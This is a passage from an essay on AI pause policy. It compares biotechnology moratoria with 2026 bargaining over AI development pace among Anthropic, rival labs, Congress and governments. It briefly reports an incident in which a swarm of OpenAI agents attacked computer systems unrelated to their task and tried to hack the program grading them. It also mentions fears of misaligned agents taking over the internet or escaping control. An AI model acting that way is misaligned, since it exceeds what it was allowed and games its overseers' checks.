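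The most durable American restriction is formally temporary, a condition that Congress has attached to the yearly budget since December 2015. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create gene-edited children, and no test of safety or public support would end it automatically. The condition also blocks trials of mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty genes outside the cell nucleus to prevent severe inherited disease. Britain legalised that treatment in 2015, and doctors there had reported eight births by July 2025.

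### Fourteen days

A limit on embryo research is the closest precedent in biology for a compromise between moral views. In 1984, a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament wrote this limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it.

Neither side's principles lead to a 14-day limit on embryo research. People who think an embryo has a full right to life from conception reject the research altogether, while people who think moral status depends on consciousness see no reason to stop so soon. The limit has some basis in biology, because the first sign of the body's layout appears at around day 15 and an embryo rarely splits into twins after that. Warnock also valued a definite limit that anyone could check by counting days. This supports the earlier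 argument that a compromise can be reasonable even if no single moral theory recommends it.

The 14-day limit lasted partly because researchers gave up almost nothing by obeying it. For decades, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for anything close to that long. In 2016, two teams reached 12 or 13 days, and pressure to relax the limit grew. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute prohibition in 2021, and Britain's fertility regulator backed a 28-day limit in 2024. Delaying the launch of superintelligence would impose heavy losses from the first year, so the parties could not count on decades of easy compliance.

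### Mirror life

The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. A mirror organism would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness from those in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them. They thought creating them would take at least a decade.

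The American policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms. No government had passed a law specifically against the research by September, according to 虎嗅网, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it so early. As with superintelligence, a single release might be irreversible and threaten most of humanity. But restraint is easier with mirror organisms because researchers can make individual mirror molecules, which might be useful as drugs, without making anything alive. Few people expect a mirror bacterium to save their lives, so the person-affecting view gives little reason to hurry.

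### Why the pauses ran late

Every pause in the table with a planned length lasted more than twice as long as planned. Cambridge's lasted 2.3 times as long, the 2014 funding pause more than three times and the bird flu halt six times. The recombinant DNA moratorium is the only one that ended roughly when its organisers intended. It had no fixed length, but it had a scheduled meeting where scientists would decide what to do next. The end of the later pauses mostly depended on officials finishing a policy, and they faced no penalty for being late.

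In the running example, delays of this kind could leave people alive today worse off than if they had refused to pause. If the alternative is a race at 30% risk, the agreed pause is 4.1 years, and people alive today would accept at most 12.5. If the pause overran by the same proportion as Cambridge's, it would last about 9.6 years, which they could still accept. If it overran by the same proportion as the bird flu halt, it would last 25 years, and their expected remaining life would be about 754 years, compared with 980 in the race. Humanity's chance of survival would rise from 87% to 96%, so longtermists would have little reason to object to the delay.

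Long pauses may not overrun by the same multiple as short ones. The 2014 funding pause ended just over two years late, and adding the same delay to the 4.1-year pause would reduce the expected remaining life of people alive today by only about 24 years. Five cases are too few to show whether a proportional or a fixed overrun is more likely. Either way, a negotiator for people alive today should treat the planned length of a conditional pause as a minimum and insist on a date when somebody must decide whether to end it.

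Most of the research resumed after the two pauses that scientists called themselves. Governments have been more willing to keep restrictions in place. The 2025 suspension became a ban on funding some research, and the budget condition on heritable editing has been in place for more than a decade. This somewhat supports Bostrom's fear that a temporary measure can become permanent, although a government may also have good reasons to keep a restriction.

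### What the pauses cost

The recombinant DNA moratorium seems to have done little harm. The National Library of Medicine concludes that it slowed progress briefly, and that clear rules and public trust then helped the work advance. Within a few years, researchers had found that the dangers were minimal. Cambridge later attracted many biotechnology laboratories, mainly because of Harvard and MIT (APHA 2000). This suggests that the city's seven-month moratorium did no lasting damage, though it doesn't prove that the moratorium helped.

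The rules on recombinant DNA research lasted much longer than the fears that prompted them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the agency's guidelines after nearly 50 years, partly to remove "red tape for low-risk research". NIH had relaxed them over the years, but an AI agreement that loosened its restrictions this slowly could harm people alive today far more than the pause itself.

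The later pauses are harder to judge. Of the 40 projects that American agencies suspended in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some scientists also complained that the agencies had suspended antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the 2026 policy would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. If the society is right, some of the harm will appear only in the next epidemic. The benefit is just as hard to see, because nobody can identify an accident that a pause prevented.

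### How far the comparison with AI holds

The biological cases are useful mainly as evidence about institutions. The moratoria that overran did so mainly because officials missed deadlines, countries moved at different speeds and nobody had to defend each extra month. An AI regulator would face the same problems. The scientists at Asilomar also had to set rules for dangers they could not yet measure, so they started with strict rules and promised to revise them as they learned more. The parties to an AI agreement could do the same.

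NIH could enforce its rules because most recombinant DNA researchers depended on its money. AI developers don't depend on public grants, but they need advanced chips and large data centres, which governments could monitor. Enforcing an AI pause is therefore more plausible than one might expect in a commercial industry, at least while training the most capable systems requires so much hardware.

Commercial pressure is still the biggest difference between these moratoria and an AI pause. In 1975, the Asilomar participants wrote that recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet. The scientists who agreed to wait risked losing priority for a discovery, but not an industry's revenue. Even in biology, restraint has been harder once companies were involved. The ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) responded to commercial efforts to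 make heritable editing seem normal. American gain-of-function policy has also left a gap for private research. The 2025 order called for a strategy within 180 days to cover work without federal funding, but the July 2026 policy still left the matter to a working group and future legislation. An AI pause with the same gap would not cover most of the leading developers.

Rivalry between states weakens the comparison further. Historians' claim that everyone observed the 1974 moratorium can only apply to scientists whose work others could see. Although the Soviet Union had signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972, it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme that decade, and the programme came to include genetic engineering. Governments that regard AI as a source of military power would have a similar reason to cheat on an AI moratorium.

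Biologists could also separate the dangerous experiments from the rest. Berg's group deferred two types of experiment and let most other work continue. But one general AI system might both help design medicines and automate the research that leads to superintelligence. Someone who steals a trained model can copy it exactly and run it on other computers. Published flu results can spread just as easily, but turning them into a virus still takes a laboratory and skill.

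Cheating would also do wider harm under an AI pause. He Jiankui's experiment affected a few children, and other scientists could still refuse to follow him. If one developer launched superintelligence during a pause, everyone would share the risk. The bird flu researchers could end their halt country by country, but an AI pause would have to end for everyone at once. The biological record therefore gives good reason to expect that negotiators could start an AI pause and that it would last longer than planned, but much less reason to expect that rival companies and states would all comply.

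No pause in biotechnology has lasted as long as the 10.6-year delay in the running example, or had such high stakes for living people. Patients who might have gained from gene editing or flu research had much less to lose than people waiting for a cure for ageing, and those patients seldom had a say in how long the pauses lasted.

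## How do real political factions bargain over the pace?

The scientists who paused their research in 1974 worked in one field and could settle most of the terms among themselves. Many more parties influence the pace of AI, including companies, campaigners, voters and rival governments, and few of them represent a single moral view. In 2026 they began to bargain openly over that pace.

### From one mind to many parties

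The minister who was unsure which moral view was right weighted each view by her credence in it. A political faction's weight depends instead on what it can do, such as train a frontier model, pass a law or swing an election. Suppose that in the running example, failed talks would lead to a race at 30% risk. With equal power on both sides, the Nash formula gives a wait of 4.1 years. With the same moral arguments, the wait would fall to 1.3 years if supporters of speed had nine-tenths of the power, and rise to about nine years if supporters of delay did.

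Factions can also bluff about what they would accept, misstate how dangerous they think AI is, or break a promise after the other side has kept its own. An agreement between them therefore needs inspectors and penalties, which the minister doesn't need because she is only making up her own mind.

Shared values would not remove this need. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post about Anthropic, defends the company's refusal to stop alone. The commenter argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if a fast launch has about an 80% chance of going well in Anthropic's hands and 60% in anyone else's.

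But a rival may believe the same about itself. Suppose two developers care only about avoiding extinction. Each thinks its own system has a 20% launch risk and the other's has a 40% risk, and each has an even chance of winning a race. The table shows the risk as either developer sees it, if waiting reduces launch risk by 10% a year.

| What happens | Launch risk, as this developer sees it |
|---|---|
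| It launches today while its rival waits | 20% |
| Both wait a year and then race | 27% |
| Both race today | 30% |
| It waits while its rival launches today | 40% |

To each developer, launching looks safer than waiting, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, although each would prefer that they both wait. They race entirely because each trusts itself more than its rival, not out of greed.

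A longer agreement helps at first. If both waited ten years before racing, the risk would be 10.5%, and neither would want to launch today. But after a little over six years, each would again think it safer to launch alone than to wait for the agreement to end. Inspectors would have to be most alert in its last few years.

### Factions do not match moral theories

Political factions don't divide neatly into AI companies with person-affecting views and pause campaigners with longtermist ones, because factual beliefs can reverse which view favors delay. Someone who cares only about people alive today may want a long delay if they think a launch is very dangerous. Under the running example's other figures, a longtermist who puts launch risk at 5% and the risk of extinction from other causes at 1% a year should launch at once.

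Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares concerns with both sides. In his September essay, he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Those are person-affecting reasons for speed, but his reasons for slowing down also concern people now alive. He fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet.

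People who want a pause disagree about tactics. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supports SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Scott Alexander, who also thinks AI is dangerous, has argued against SURA.

Supporters of fast progress are also divided. Rao (2026) defends a slower pace in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Someone who accepts that reasoning can support a slowdown without giving up long-run speed.

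### The calls to slow down

Employees of AI companies issued the first large appeal of 2026 in July. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The two developers in the table face the same problem.

Many of the signatories still wanted rapid progress. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz says he thinks most of them wanted AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents wanted it to. He quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to braking a car, and pacing to declining a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000.

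On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for slower progress. His first reason was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

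He proposed three steps. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the access an employee has. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law stood in the way. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz describes the responses that day. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier appeals, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let independent evaluators into the company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

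### What Amodei offered each side

Amodei presents Anthropic's whole strategy as "a middle way" between not building AI and letting companies build it recklessly fast. In his view, not building it would mean that humanity loses its benefits or authoritarian states build it first.

Amodei's terms offer something to both sides. Supporters of speed would keep most of it, because companies would go on training models and progress would "still seem fast". He says that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. Supporters of caution would get evaluators and, if the plan worked, an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. Amodei believes that spending that time on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

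He also explains why he did not want a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. This argument for pausing late depends on facts about AI research, not on how much future generations count.

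In the running example, people who hold either moral view oppose both of Amodei's extremes. They reject a permanent ban and prefer an orderly launch to a reckless race, so neither side has to concede anything to accept a point between the two. Delaying launch by one year would lower its risk from 20% to 18% and leave people alive today slightly better off than launching immediately. A second year of delay would lower the risk to 16.2%, but people alive today could then expect to live about two years less than if launch happened now. The two views therefore begin to conflict near the upper end of what Amodei suggested.

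### Sincere, or good for business?

Critics quickly pointed out what the companies stood to gain. A common limit on the pace of development can help the leading company by making it harder for others to overtake it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, the industry should not regulate itself.

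The economics of building ever larger models may also have given companies a reason to slow down. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch.

Politics gave the companies another reason to compromise, because refusing was now likely to turn out worse for them. Berkowitz writes that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

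David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to prove their sincerity by slowing down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit. This is a reasonable test of whether a company will make sacrifices for its stated beliefs. But a sincere company could still fail it, because slowing alone might give the lead to someone it trusts less.

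Anthropic took some steps alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

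Outsiders could not easily tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. One commenter on the forum post asked whether the company had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to hurt the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. The transfer of senior staff is better evidence of sincerity, because they could otherwise have been improving Anthropic's products.

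### How much delay did the promises buy?

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland estimates that if companies kept up the 14-day wait as AI research became automated, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He expects the six-week pretraining delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue.

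Häggström calculated more simply that if six more generations of models stood between today's and one that escaped control, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90, but he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

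In the running example, an 84-day delay would lower launch risk by half a percentage point, and a three-day delay would lower it by less than 0.02 points. Even the three-day delay would be worthwhile on a person-affecting view, because about half a million people would die of ordinary causes in that time, but the lower launch risk would save an expected 1.4 million. Delays this short serve both sides' interests, so offering them shows little willingness to compromise over values.

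Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, traces the modest terms to Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz reads this as a claim that careful management and moderate caution will be enough. He accepts that good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low. He also doubts Anthropic's "race to the top", the strategy of leading the field so that others copy its safety practices, because the company's pursuit of superintelligence draws others into pursuing it too.

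They again disagree about facts. A few months may matter a great deal if careful engineering can make a launch safe, but will probably achieve little if alignment needs a breakthrough.

### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

President Trump rejected the September call to slow down. Parekh recalls that the leaders of four big technology companies agreed to it within hours, that Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented, and that Washington then "called it a hoax". Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on, so it has a commercial interest in faster AI development.

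On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a different kind of agreement, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei welcomed it for advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord did little for people who wanted delay, since a company could comply and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

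China is the main obstacle to a longer delay. Berkowitz found no similar change in attitude there. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months and argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. His limit is therefore strategic and would stay the same regardless of how much weight anyone gave to future generations.

He wants to negotiate with China and also to keep restricting its access to advanced chips. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. These aims are in tension. The American lead would let the United States slow down without falling behind, but an agreement that preserved that lead would require China to accept second place in a technology of great military value. China would have little reason to sign unless it feared an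 uncontrolled AI more than falling behind, or got something in return.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would be a hard signal to fake, but it would use up part of the American lead before talks had produced anything.

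There has been modest cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline does not slow anyone down, but a treaty would need channels like it.

Europe has done little to slow frontier AI development. In July, an amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those requirements mainly cover uses such as hiring and credit, so they would not have set the pace of frontier research.

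### A speed limit and three bills

In his November essay, Amodei outlined how American law could pace AI development. Frontier companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement. The government could also block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities.

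He describes the waiting period as a way to draw a line on a spectrum of how much AI contributes to AI research. At one end, companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data. At the other, a model might build its successor without any human understanding the process. Banning all AI help with research would be impractical, but a fixed wait gives people time to examine each model before it helps build the next.

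Both sides have reason to worry about the proposal. A government agency could lengthen the wait "substantially", so a representative of people alive today should want a limit on that power to prevent an endless pause. Supporters of delay should worry about exceptions. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that companies set their own speed limits but may exceed them to avoid falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". If each company judged its rivals for itself, as the two developers in the table do, companies could use the exception so often that the limits had little effect. A legal limit on every frontier company would avoid this within one country.

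By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all would let states keep stricter rules.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
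| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's outline and has one Republican backer. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If AI is already speeding up its own development, that may be too late to slow the period the limits were meant for.

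Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree on other points, but both want federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and both want companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the rules. People with very different estimates of the danger can support the same institutions, because a regulator able to slow AI development does not have to decide in advance how much to slow it.

### Three kinds of pause

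The events of 2026 give a rough idea of how long each of Bostrom's three kinds of pause could last. The table shows the launch risk remaining after each pause, starting from 20%. One column assumes steady safety progress of 10% a year, as in the running example, and the other assumes Bostrom's burst of progress once a capable system exists.

| Kind of pause | Possible length | Risk left with steady progress | Risk left with an early burst | Main danger |
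|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader uses up its lead | 3 months | 19.5% | 14.8% | A less careful rival catches up |
| National moratorium | 6 to 12 months | 18% to 19% | 11% to 13% | Military control, or development moving abroad |
| International agreement | 10 years | 7.0% | 7.5% | Cheating, or a pause that never ends |

Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of a leading company pausing, and nobody had to negotiate it. With steady progress, three months would achieve only 4% of the risk reduction that ten years would. With an early burst of progress, they would achieve about 40%. This partly explains why people who expect AI to speed up safety research are content with short delays. But the burst comes only once a dangerous system exists to study, and a company that has used up its lead on earlier delays could not pause then.

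A national moratorium could legally last for decades, but its supporters would have to defend it at every election once foreign developers began to catch up. If Amodei is right about the United States' lead, the country could wait at most the six to twelve months in the table without falling behind.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary, although it is the hardest kind of pause to get. A faction's choice among the three therefore depends heavily on whether it expects alignment to take months or decades.

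### What voters want

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast. Pew had already found this in February, well before the company leaders spoke up.

Someone who says AI development is "too fast" might want anything from a two-month speed limit to a permanent ban. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, asked a more specific question in a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, a figure that combines people who would allow it once it was proven safe and controllable with people who would never allow it. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

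Like the other polls, this survey did not ask people to weigh a safer launch against an earlier cure for ageing. Public opinion still affects the bargaining, because politicians who expect to gain votes by restricting AI can credibly threaten companies with tougher rules. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift.

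### Values, beliefs or interests?

In a moral compromise, someone accepts a launch date that is worse by their own values, given their own beliefs about the risk, because others have different values. Little that happened in 2026 fits this definition. The delays that companies accepted were so short that, in the running example, people with either moral view would have wanted them anyway.

Changes in factual beliefs explain more. Amodei says that in 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense, but that faster progress and a serious incident changed his mind. Many researchers at competing companies signed the July statement before the autumn election campaign peaked. People who disagree about future generations can agree that a system nobody understands should not build its own successor.

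The factions' interests explain the terms better than their beliefs do. The companies that endorsed a slower pace mostly wanted their competitors to slow down too, and Amodei judged how much delay was acceptable by the size of the lead over China. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone. A firm that takes the danger seriously and also wants to stay ahead would probably act this way, so this pattern can't settle whether critics are right about Anthropic's motives.

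Politics has therefore hardly tested the moral disagreement. In the running example, people alive today would wait at most 1.4 years rather than launch today at 20% risk, but the bills and promises of 2026 concern delays of weeks or months. If governments began to negotiate over delays of years, people who now agree on a slower pace could come to disagree.
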